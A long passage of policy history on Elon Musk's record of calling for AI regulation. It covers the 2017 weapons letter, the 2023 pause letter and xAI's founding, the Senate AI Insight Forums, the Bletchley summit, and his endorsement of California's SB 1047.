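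Walsh helped to organise a second letter in August 2017, addressed to the states in that convention. According to the press release, the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries signed it. Musk signed as the head of SpaceX and Tesla, and Demis Hassabis signed for DeepMind. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders welcomed a new group of government experts on the subject. They regretted that its first meeting had been cancelled because some states had not paid their contributions, and begged the states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The word "ban" is in the first sentence of the press release but not in the letter, and Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was more cautious. Musk had endorsed a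 ban in 2015.

Walsh credited the 2015 letter with helping to begin formal talks, which 123 states agreed to in December 2016. He may be right, though he was judging his own work, and states had already met on the subject in April 2015, before the letter appeared. The talks have not produced a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying a Reuters report, says about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

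A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would have had little effect on Musk's businesses, since neither Tesla nor SpaceX was selling them. The countries best able to build these weapons have been free to refuse a ban, which is discouraging for his broader 2014 suggestion of international oversight of AI. Such weapons are probably an easier case than superintelligence, because diplomats can at least picture the harm.

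### What the pause letter asked for

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023 and reached the press a week later. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories by then, including the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The total eventually passed 31,000. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) explains that its staff wrote the text in consultation with the heads of several non-profit groups and experts such as Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. Some early signatures were fake because people shared the letter before its planned release and pranksters added names. Musk's was genuine, and he has since answered questions about it in court.

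The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released eight days before the letter's date, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. The pause would not have applied to products already on sale, research on smaller models, or the many companies that only used AI. The institute said the call concerned a "very small pool of actors".

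The letter gives no measure of a system's power. The institute later suggested a compute threshold. Because it did not specify a number and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4, a competitor could not have been sure whether its own model exceeded the threshold.

During the halt, laboratories and independent experts were to agree on shared safety protocols and have outsiders audit them, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt to convict, and nobody knew how to meet that standard for a large AI model. The supporting footnote cites a much lower standard, an international principle that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk".

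The signatories also wanted developers and policymakers to speed up work on a permanent system of regulation, and listed seven things it should include at a minimum. The first two were new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, and oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and "large pools of computational capability". Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks, so an authority that knows where the large collections of chips are also knows who could be training such a model. It would not have to rely on companies to volunteer the information, which was a weakness of the agency Musk had described to the governors. But the signatories wanted a verifiable halt at once, and governments had not yet built this tracking, the most plausible way to verify one.

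The third measure was provenance and watermarking systems. Watermarking, which hides a recognisable pattern in AI-generated text or images, would help people tell real material from synthetic, and related techniques would trace leaked models. The fourth was auditing and certification of AI systems by outsiders, though the letter does not say whether a company could release a system that failed an audit. The fifth was liability for harm that AI causes, but the letter does not specify whether the developer, the business using the system or the person operating it would have to pay. The last two measures were public money for safety research and well-funded institutions to deal with the economic and political disruption AI would cause.

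These proposals go well beyond anything Musk had proposed in his own words, though they are not a draft law. He repeated his own proposal on Fox News in April 2023, within weeks of signing the letter.

| Question | Pause letter | Musk in person, 2017 to April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens first? | Laboratories halt their largest training runs | An agency finds out what AI developers are doing |
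| When do companies have to stop? | At once, before any new rules exist | Later, if regulators are not yet satisfied |
| What does the authority watch? | Highly capable systems and large collections of computing power | The state of AI work in general |
| Which rules follow? | Audits, certification, watermarking and liability, among others | Whatever the agency finds necessary for public safety |
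| Is there a time limit? | At least six months for the halt | None |

The main difference is the order of steps. In Musk's sequence, a government should understand the technology before it restricts anyone. The letter puts the halt first, on the assumption that the race is moving too fast for a government to learn beforehand, and the halt is meant to give people time to learn. Someone could support both, with the halt as an emergency measure and the agency for the long run. Musk never explained in these terms how they fitted together, and the safest reading is that he shared the alarm in the letter and agreed with its general direction. The institute said that not all signatories agreed with the letter "a hundred percent".

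No leading laboratory announced a halt in response to the letter, and no government imposed one. The institute pointed to other effects. That same week, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, a Washington campaign group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, urged governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. The institute said UNESCO used the letter in its appeal, but the timing alone does not show that the letter prompted the group's complaint. Seven months later, President Biden introduced a reporting duty for the largest models that resembles the tracking measure, though officials may have had other reasons for adopting it. The institute had admitted from the start that its wider programme would take longer than six months, and hoped the pause would "channel the political will".

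The institute compared its proposal to the 1970s halt on experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Biologists kept to that halt and met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on safety rules. But they belonged to a fairly small scientific community, while AI companies were competing for customers and investors. Musk had made this point about competition to the governors, so by his own reasoning the voluntary half of the letter was likely to fail, and its chance of success depended on the government moratorium.

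### Signing a pause while starting a competitor

When Musk signed the letter, he owned a new AI company that he had not announced. He had incorporated xAI on 9 March 2023, five days before GPT-4 came out. He announced the company on 12 July, before the six-month pause would have ended on 22 September. Fortune (2023) reported that its team included people recruited from DeepMind and Microsoft.

In December 2024, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI argued that the March 2023 letter was "a call for only OpenAI to stop development", since no other company had a system at GPT-4's level at the time. That overstates the case. The letter covered every laboratory training a system stronger than GPT-4, even those that had not yet matched it, so Google would also have had to stop any such run, and xAI could not have started one. But the burden would certainly have fallen on the leaders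 first. A company with no model loses little from a pause in training the most powerful systems, and it can use the time to hire staff and buy chips.

How much xAI would have gained from a pause is harder to say. In response to the worry that other countries might use the pause to overtake the United States, the institute said that six months was too short to catch up. xAI's progress is consistent with this. When its chatbot Grok appeared in November 2023, almost eight months after xAI's incorporation, the company placed the model behind it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A pause would have narrowed the gap without closing it. *Grok This*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, noted that Grok did not breach the letter's terms, because more than six months had passed and the model was weaker than GPT-4, but said that it fit poorly with the intent of a letter against a "dangerous race".

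Musk first explained himself in June 2023, before he had announced xAI, when he said "I didn't think anyone would actually agree" (Mollman, 2023). At the company's launch the next month, he said that a pause did not "seem realistic" and that he wanted to "create a third option" beside OpenAI and Google (*Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*, 2026). If he expected the race to continue whatever he signed, he could believe that a pause would be best and still prepare to compete. He had also long wanted a rival to Google. But the failure of the pause cannot be why he started xAI, since he incorporated it before the letter was published. And if he never expected anyone to agree, his signature was more a statement of opinion than an attempt to bring about a pause.

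The question came up again in 2026, when Musk testified in his case against OpenAI and its lawyer, William Savitt, asked why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed. According to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a copy of notes taken at the trial, Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" signed by hundreds of others. The notes wrongly date xAI's incorporation after the signature, which makes the omission look more innocent than it was. Musk's description of the letter is accurate, but it does not answer Savitt's question. Most of the other signatories were not secretly starting a competitor to the company the letter most affected, and readers who knew Musk was could have given his name less weight.

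## Meetings with senators and ministers in 2023

### Television and a private meeting

In an April 2023 interview with Tucker Carlson of Fox News, within three weeks of the pause letter's release, Musk recommended a more gradual approach than a halt. He again compared AI regulation with the regulation of food and aviation. According to PYMNTS, he wanted an agency to seek insight into AI, then ask the industry for its opinion, and then propose rules, which he hoped the major AI companies would accept, if "grudgingly". He had proposed much the same sequence to the governors in 2017, but without the consultation. A regulator can learn a great deal from consulting companies, but doing so also gives them a say in the rules meant to restrain them.

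In the Fox News report that RICentral carried, Musk called being regulated "arduous" and said that a rocket launch needs approval from perhaps half a dozen federal agencies as well as state ones. Few other AI executives have such experience, which makes his acceptance of a regulator more believable. On 16 April he also brought up his meeting with President Obama again, saying that it was their only one-on-one meeting and that he had used it to push for AI regulation (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’*).

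On 26 April he spent more than an hour with Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who led the Senate majority. In a post reproduced by Silicon UK (2023), Musk said he had met Schumer "and many members of Congress about artificial intelligence regulation", and that society comes to regulate whatever affects public safety so that companies "do not cut corners". Schumer's statement, quoted in The Hill's *Musk meets with Schumer on Capitol Hill* (2023), by contrast began with Tesla's large plant in Buffalo, New York, before adding, "And we talked about AI." Musk told reporters that they had also discussed the economy. AI had likewise shared the agenda with Tesla's business when he visited the governors.

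### The first AI Insight Forum

In June Schumer promised a series of closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums, because he thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. He opened the first on 13 September with an argument close to Musk's case for early rules, saying that if Congress waited until AI had taken hold in society, "it will have been too late" (prepared text, *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*).

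Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, counted 22 participants and more than 65 senators, about two-thirds of the Senate. Besides Musk, the guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Arvind Krishna of IBM and Bill Gates. Union presidents and civil rights leaders also attended. The only academic was Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who has studied bias in algorithms and who tried to draw attention to harms that AI was already causing. A guest list published by CDIA, a trade association, gives Musk's position as chief executive of X and Tesla. It omits xAI, which he had announced two months earlier and which made him a competitor of Altman, Pichai and Zuckerberg, though reporters did mention the company.

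Each participant had three minutes to speak on any topic, and then Schumer and his Republican co-host, Mike Rounds of South Dakota, led a discussion. Senators listened and could not ask questions. One of them was John Hickenlooper, who as governor of Colorado had asked Musk in 2017 what leaders should do. He told the press that the speakers went through several rounds and argued with one another, according to Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation* (2023).

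No transcript of the discussion is public. The evidence consists of Schumer's official statements, the prepared remarks that some executives released, and what people told reporters afterwards, sometimes anonymously. Musk spoke without a script, so there is no prepared text to compare with other people's accounts.

In the best-known moment, Schumer asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. He said in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks* that "every single person raised their hands", while Musk told reporters that "almost everyone did". This discrepancy matters less than the broad wording of the question, since a "role" could mean paying for research, setting voluntary standards or licensing every large model. Krishna, for instance, opposed the licences that other companies favoured and wanted the government to regulate risky uses of AI, so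 he could raise his hand without changing his position.

### What Musk said outside the room

Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a 'referee'* (2023) has the fullest record of what Musk told reporters that day. He said it was "important for us to have a referee", as in sport, where games are better because someone makes sure players obey the rules and play fairly. *Tech titans meet US lawmakers, Musk seeks 'referee' for AI* (Shepardson, Warburton and Stone, 2023) quotes him adding that a regulator would make sure companies act safely and "in the interest of the general public".

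The referee comparison appeals to people who dislike regulation, since few people think referees are hostile to football. But a referee enforces rules that a league has already written. AI had no such rules, and deciding what they should be was the hard part. Musk seems to have known this, because he went on to describe how the rules would be made. He said a group would first form to understand the situation, rather than "jumping in at the deep end and making rules". It would then propose rules, hear the industry's objections and reach "sort of a consensus", which would become law or regulation.

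American agencies already make rules in roughly this way. An agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule with legal force, but Congress must first pass a law giving it that power. Musk put the law at the end, so his group would have to start work without the authority to make companies answer its questions. He also told reporters that Congress was "not yet" ready to be the referee. Six weeks later, President Biden partly avoided this problem by basing the reporting duty in his executive order on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that already let the government demand information from companies.

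Musk also said there was "some chance above zero that AI will kill us all", but he thought the chance was low. This was a much milder claim than his 2018 statement that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, although both could be true if he was comparing how bad the outcomes would be in 2018.

Several outlets reported that Musk had called for a federal department of AI. Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* (2023) took this from CNBC, whose story Newsio (2023) reposted. CNBC reported that he made the call in conversation with reporters, but did not quote him asking for a department. It quoted or paraphrased his view that such a body would probably work like the FAA or the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the direct quotation that Fox Business printed, he predicted that a regulatory agency that "stands on its own", similar to the FAA or the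 Federal Communications Commission, was "likely at some point".

None of the bodies he named is a department, the American term for a ministry whose head sits in the president's cabinet. CNBC's reading was understandable, since he had asked for an agency on Fox News in April. He probably wanted a regulator and expected Congress to create a separate agency eventually, but in his recorded remarks he did not demand one from the senators that day.

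### What participants said about him

Accounts of the meeting agree that Musk's main theme was the danger of AI. Attendees said that he and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt raised existential risks, while Zuckerberg talked about whether companies should publish their models and Gates about feeding the hungry (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*). Musk reportedly spoke of a "civilisational risk" (The Independent, *Elon Musk warns of ‘civilisational risk’ posed by AI*).

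*Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023), published by Bloomberg, gives the most detailed account, based on an interview with one unnamed person in the room. Musk reportedly told the senators about future data centres big enough to see from space, with an intelligence that is hard to comprehend. He also reportedly said he had raised the dangers of superintelligence with senior officials on an earlier trip to China. Musk confirmed the "double-edged sword" remark to reporters, which makes the rest of the account somewhat more credible.

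According to the same person, Musk told the senators not to worry about self-driving cars and to concentrate on what he called deeper AI. This is consistent with his 2018 distinction between narrow AI and digital superintelligence. The advice was also convenient for him, because driving software was the one kind of AI that Tesla was selling to the public in large numbers. If he did not count that software as advanced AI, his 2020 post accepting regulation for Tesla was a smaller commitment than it seemed.

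It is less clear whether the participants debated a new agency. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said that "there was no discussion of that". Fung, in *Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg meeting in Washington*, reports that she heard several people suggest giving more responsibility to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that sets technical standards. However, Jalonick and O'Brien list an independent agency among the ideas under discussion, and Miller reports calls both for a new agency and for using existing bodies such as NIST. Perhaps people mentioned an agency without seriously debating it. According to NBC Bay Area, Schumer told reporters that the morning group had not discussed licensing in detail and would take it up in the afternoon. Altman was among the executives who stayed for that session.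 Musk does not propose a department to the senators in any of these accounts.

Musk had another chance to make his case later that day, when he met privately with Kevin McCarthy, the Republican Speaker of the House (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Calls for AI ‘Regulatory Structure,’ Warns Congress of Risk*, 2023). Schumer had also spoken to McCarthy about AI and found him encouraging. Any AI law would have needed to pass the House as well as the Senate, but the House removed McCarthy as Speaker three weeks later.

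### Warren, Hawley and Rounds

Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, attended the forum and objected to how it worked. Before it began, she told Bloomberg Government that it would let the technology industry lobby Congress "without anybody to push back against them" (*Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*). Tech Brew (2023) reports that she also called it wrong for billionaires to lobby "behind closed doors with no questions asked".

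A Washington Examiner reporter asked whether she had been able to question Musk about the use of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in the war in Ukraine. She replied that the rules did not allow questions. Senators therefore also could not ask Musk in that session what xAI would have to report to the referee he proposed, or how Tesla fitted into his proposal.

Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, did not attend the forum. He called it a "giant cocktail party" for big technology companies and told the New York Times that it was the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*). Hawley also argued that executives support regulation in general but resist specific proposals (Communications Daily, *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum*).

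That week Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, had proposed a framework with an independent oversight body, licences for AI development and a right for people to sue companies over harm. Blumenthal argued that government should do for AI what it had done for the safety of aircraft, cars and drugs, which was almost the same argument Musk usually made. Musk did not endorse the framework in the remarks that reporters recorded that day, although doing so would have helped show how firmly he wanted the regulation he described. Blumenthal also hoped that every executive at the forum would testify to his subcommittee under oath.

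Schumer said that a closed meeting let people speak in an "unvarnished" way, without the time limits of a public hearing, but speakers at this one were limited to three-minute turns. Dick Durbin, the Democratic chairman of the Judiciary Committee, usually preferred open meetings but thought that a closed one was more informal and "not a bad step". His view has some merit, since executives tend to recite prepared statements on camera, though several released such statements for this meeting anyway. An informal talk was also a poor way to find out whether Musk, who owned an AI company, would accept a rule that hurt it.

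Rounds, the co-host, objected on grounds of timing and purpose. Asked whether senators were ready to write legislation, he answered, "Absolutely not". This was close to Musk's "not yet", though Schumer was promising a bill within months. But Rounds also told the forum that AI would be one of the main tools of the modern soldier, that America had to lead in it, and that the moment resembled the start of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb (Fox News, 2023). Musk had been comparing AI with nuclear weapons since 2014 to argue for restraint, whereas Rounds used the comparison to argue for getting there first. Todd Young of Indiana, the other Republican host, warned against overregulation in a statement from his office, *Young, Colleagues Host First "AI Insight Forum" with Tech Leaders* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2023). With two of the four hosts holding these views, the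 agreement on "a role" for government was unlikely to lead quickly to a strict law.

### The AI Safety Summit

Seven weeks later Musk was in England for the AI Safety Summit. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had invited governments, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. According to Skeptic's *Are Governments Prepared to Keep AI Safe?*, representatives of 28 countries attended.

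On 1 November Musk told reporters at the Bletchley summit that the aim was a "third-party referee", an independent body that could observe leading AI companies and raise the alarm if it had concerns. He said he did not know what the fair rules would be and that insight had to come before oversight. This referee was weaker than the one he had described in Washington, which would have made sure that companies acted safely. A body that could only observe and warn would have little control over companies, although a public warning from a respected institution can damage a company's reputation and lead a government to act.

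It is harder to establish what Musk did in the sessions than what he did in the Senate. On the first day, delegates met in small closed groups to discuss misuse of AI, loss of control over it and similar topics. The British government's published summaries record each group's views but do not attribute remarks to individuals. Musk was one of more than a hundred guests, and no public record links any passage in the official texts to him.

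The following evening, Musk and Sunak talked for most of an hour at Lancaster House, a government mansion in London, before an invited audience of technology leaders. X, which Musk owns, carried the recording afterwards. Journalists in the room could not ask questions, so once again nobody independent could press him on details. *Elon and Rishi's unseemly love-in* (2023), in *The Spectator Australia*, complained that a prime minister was asking a foreign billionaire to shape British rules, although it wrongly placed the conversation at Bletchley.

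In the recording, Musk is asked, "What should a government like ours be doing?" He answers that most software does not threaten the public, since nobody dies when an app crashes, but that digital superintelligence does, which gives government a role. He says that he deals with regulators around the world over cars, rockets and satellites and agrees with nearly all of their rules. He adds that people in Silicon Valley who have never dealt with a regulator fear that one would crush innovation and slow them down.

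Musk conceded that regulation "will be annoying, it's true", but said experience had shown that "having a referee is a good thing", as Gulf News quoted him. Seal (2023) used the concession as a headline, *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*. It is among the more persuasive things Musk said on the subject, because he admitted that regulation would burden companies. But the regulators he found annoying can ground a rocket or force a carmaker to recall a model, and he was not asking for an AI body with such powers.

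Sunak described a new government institute that would test models independently of the companies that built them. Musk agreed with the approach and noted that AI was improving faster than governments were used to moving. He said that a body that had insight and could tell the public about its concerns would achieve a great deal, even without firm rules or the power to enforce them. In 2017 he had wanted companies to wait until regulators were satisfied, but by November 2023 he was willing to call it a success if officials could examine models and publicly raise concerns. He may have lowered his demand to something he thought governments could deliver quickly. The new demand would also place little burden on a young company like xAI.

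Musk also backed Sunak's disputed decision to invite China. "If they're not participants, it's pointless," he said, according to the Press Association report in LBC's *Sunak branded 'out of touch'*. China's participation was his answer to the problem that a national regulator has no authority over a rival state. He did not seem very optimistic about it, judging from a cartoon he had posted on X that day, in which delegates at an AI safety summit warn of catastrophe while privately hoping to build the technology first.

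Musk and Sunak spent much of the hour on other subjects. Musk predicted that there would "come a point where no job is needed", which became the basis for the headline of The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023). He also suggested that an AI friend could help one of his sons, who found it hard to make friends. Sunak did not ask him which powers the referee should have, or whether xAI would submit its models to it.

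### What followed in Washington

The Senate held eight more forums that autumn. Fortune (2023) reported that 165 guests attended the nine sessions, and that Schumer now called comprehensive bipartisan legislation "exceedingly ambitious", though in September he had said it would take months. Musk did not return for the eighth forum, on 6 December, although it dealt with the danger he cared about most. Schumer asked its 17 participants for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor, noticed that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Musk also had a financial interest in AI, but he had told reporters that the chance was above zero.

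After the last session, Rounds said it was time for the committees to say what interested them. In May 2024 the four hosts published a roadmap for AI policy, which asked for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research and development outside defence. Schumer had said after the first forum, on 13 September, that one participant wanted $32 billion for innovation. On safety, the roadmap encouraged companies to test their systems and asked committees to work out when the law should require testing before release. It did not recommend a new agency to act as the referee proposed at the first forum.

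Congress ended 2024 without passing a general law on AI, as John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, had predicted on the day of the first forum. Congress was divided and had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, which is enough to explain the outcome. The only federal duty that resembled Musk's insight stage was the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order. Shepardson and colleagues noted in their story about the forum that the White House was already working on that order. The idea of tracking the largest models also appeared in the pause letter and in proposals by several researchers and companies, so the resemblance alone does not show that Musk influenced the order, and nobody has produced other evidence that he did.

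### What followed in Britain

On the first day of the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and committed to study the risks together and develop their own policies. The declaration is not legally binding and creates no regulator. Diplomats had negotiated the text beforehand, and the British government published it on the day Musk arrived, so he could not have altered it at the summit.

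Britain's AI Safety Institute was closer to Musk's proposal. Its staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities, publish some of their findings and advise the government, but they cannot forbid a release. This is nearly the referee Musk described on 1 November, a public body that watches and can raise the alarm. Leading AI companies agreed at the summit to work with governments on testing models before and after release. Their cooperation was voluntary, so the institute depended on them for access to unreleased models. Sunak (2023) spoke of giving people "peace of mind" in his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

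The institute's origins are also evidence against Musk having had any special influence on it. It grew out of a government taskforce on advanced AI that Sunak had set up months earlier with £100 million, and he announced it in a speech on 26 October, a week before the two men talked. In that speech he also said that Britain would not rush to regulate, because a government should not write laws about something it did not yet fully understand. Musk was therefore approving a policy that Sunak had already chosen. At Bletchley, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a similar American institute. She had been governor of Rhode Island when Musk raised Tesla's dealership problem with her in 2017.

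Chinese officials and Senator Schumer had both begun work on AI rules before they met Musk in 2023. China's internet regulator published draft rules for services that generate text and images in April. Musk visited China at the end of May, and the government issued the rules in July. Schumer announced on 13 April that he was preparing AI legislation, about two weeks before Musk came to his office.

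Musk more plausibly contributed attention. The first Insight Forum, in September, drew more than 65 senators, and the famous guests they came to see spoke for three minutes each. Apart from the hosts, Miller lists only two senators who came to any part of the December forum on catastrophic risk, where Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists working on the question, were among the guests explaining how the danger might arise. Musk cannot take credit for the whole difference, because the novelty had worn off by December and Gates, Altman and Zuckerberg had also been guests in September.

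## The endorsement of California's SB 1047 in August 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco in the California Senate, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, while the Senate hosts in Washington were putting together their roadmap. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions between March and late August. Unlike Musk's own requests, the bill set exact thresholds, duties and penalties.

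### What the bill would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027 these were models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same compute threshold as in Biden's executive order, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A company that further trained, or fine-tuned, somebody else's covered model took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

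The duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which the bill defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of loss from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it; and other comparably serious harms. The third kind comes closest to what Musk feared, and would have fitted the share-trading AI he described to the governors in 2017, which starts a war by misdirecting an airliner. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

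Most of the bill's requirements applied before a developer started training a model. The developer had to protect the model against theft and tampering, and be able to promptly shut down the model and every copy under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for critical harm, when it would order a shutdown, and what compliance meant, in enough detail for an outsider to check. It had to publish the protocol with trade secrets and dangerous details redacted, and show the full version to the state attorney general on request.

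A second set of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything except training and evaluation. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained, but it made that judgement itself and did not need a permit.

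Several provisions would have helped the state find out whether companies had judged honestly. From 2026, an independent auditor would check each developer every year, and a senior executive would sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours of discovering them. Incidents would include the theft of a model, the failure of a control, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event increased the risk of critical harm. Companies would not be allowed to stop or punish employees for reporting concerns to the attorney general or the state labour commissioner, and would have to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints. Operators of very large computing clusters would have to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model. This last requirement resembles the tracking of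 computing power proposed in the pause letter.

The attorney general would have enforced the bill's requirements through civil suits. For a violation that harmed people or property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. A court could also award damages or order a company to change its conduct.

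The bill was weaker than the licensing scheme Musk had in effect described to the governors, but much stronger than the referee he had requested at Bletchley. It also did not follow the order of steps he had called for, since it imposed reporting duties and binding rules together and left officials to revise the thresholds as they learned.

Fear of human extinction was part of the debate in Sacramento, although the bill never mentioned it. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing, opens with a statement by current and former employees of leading AI companies, who listed risks from entrenched inequality to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction".

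### What the August amendments removed

The Senate approved SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May, but the version that reached the Assembly floor was milder. The Assembly's Appropriations Committee passed it in mid-August with what THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) called significant amendments. The headline of Crouse's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (2024) credits them to Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees that describes itself as safety-focused.

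Earlier versions of the bill would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The committee dropped it and moved its remaining work to the existing Government Operations Agency. The bill kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations, and its members could have no financial interest in the companies concerned. The committee also removed the criminal penalty for lying in a safety certification. Earlier versions had required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. The amended bill required only "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law that is easier to meet. The attorney general could no longer seek civil penalties before any harm had occurred, unless there was an imminent threat, but could still ask a court to order a company to comply.

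The removal of penalties before harm matters most to the argument for proactive regulation, because a careless company that had not yet caused harm would have faced no penalty, though its duties still applied before any harm occurred. Musk had been asking for a dedicated agency since 2017, but the amended bill he endorsed no longer created the new division. He may not have minded, since his 2023 remarks about a referee did not specify who would employ it, but he did not comment on the change in his post.

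The bill was amended once more on 22 August, and LexBlog reported that the change appeared to affect only the composition of the board. Musk posted after this last amendment, so his support applies to the text that the legislature passed.

### The post of 26 August

Musk published his endorsement on X on Monday 26 August. He called it "a tough call" that would "make some people upset", but wrote that, all things considered, "California should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill". He added, "For over 20 years, I have been an advocate for AI regulation", and compared this with regulating any product or technology that might endanger the public, his usual comparison since 2017. Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* includes the full text.

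Musk hedged the endorsement three times in one sentence, with "tough call", "all things considered" and "probably". He did not explain which parts of the bill he liked or what made the decision hard. This was lukewarm for somebody who had called the lack of AI oversight insane in 2018, but the hedging suggests that he had thought about the drawbacks, and he was publicly backing a specific bill. California legislators had introduced 65 AI bills that session, according to a Reuters count that Fox Business repeated, and SB 1047 was the one aimed at catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. Supporting it was consistent with his long-standing view that the danger lay in advanced systems.

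Musk exaggerated when he claimed to have advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, which would mean he started before August 2004. His earliest public request for it on record was an answer at MIT in October 2014, less than ten years before the post. In December 2022 he had put the figure at over a decade, which was also an exaggeration.

Musk might have been counting private conversations, or years in which he worried about AI without saying so publicly, or he might have typed the wrong number. None of these makes him an advocate of regulation in 2004. The exaggeration is odd because he gained little from it. His documented record began before OpenAI existed and eight years before xAI did, which shows that he did not invent his concern to protect either company. But the exaggeration does make his unsupported recollections elsewhere less credible, including his account of what he told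 President Obama.

### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

Musk's post put him at odds with most of the large companies the bill would have covered. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents, worried that the bill would hamper innovation, and Anthropic and Musk as cautious supporters. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

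Altman, Zuckerberg and Pichai were all at the first Insight Forum when Schumer asked for a show of hands on whether government should have a role in regulating AI. Less than a year later, their companies opposed SB 1047, which would have given California a role in regulating the largest models. Senator Hawley's complaint that executives oppose specific proposals applied to them, but not to Musk in this case.

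Anthropic pressed for changes to the bill in July, and after the amendments it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had been heavily involved in keeping the final version from becoming too burdensome. Anthropic's support was about as hedged as Musk's, but unlike him, the company explained in detail what it wanted changed.

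The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was among the loudest critics. Crowley (2024), in *Global regulations*, lists it with Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi as believing that the bill would stifle innovation and drive companies out of the area. Pelosi, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, represented San Francisco in Congress, as Wiener did in the state senate. Her opposition was more awkward for Governor Gavin Newsom's allies than an investor's because she was a senior member of his party.

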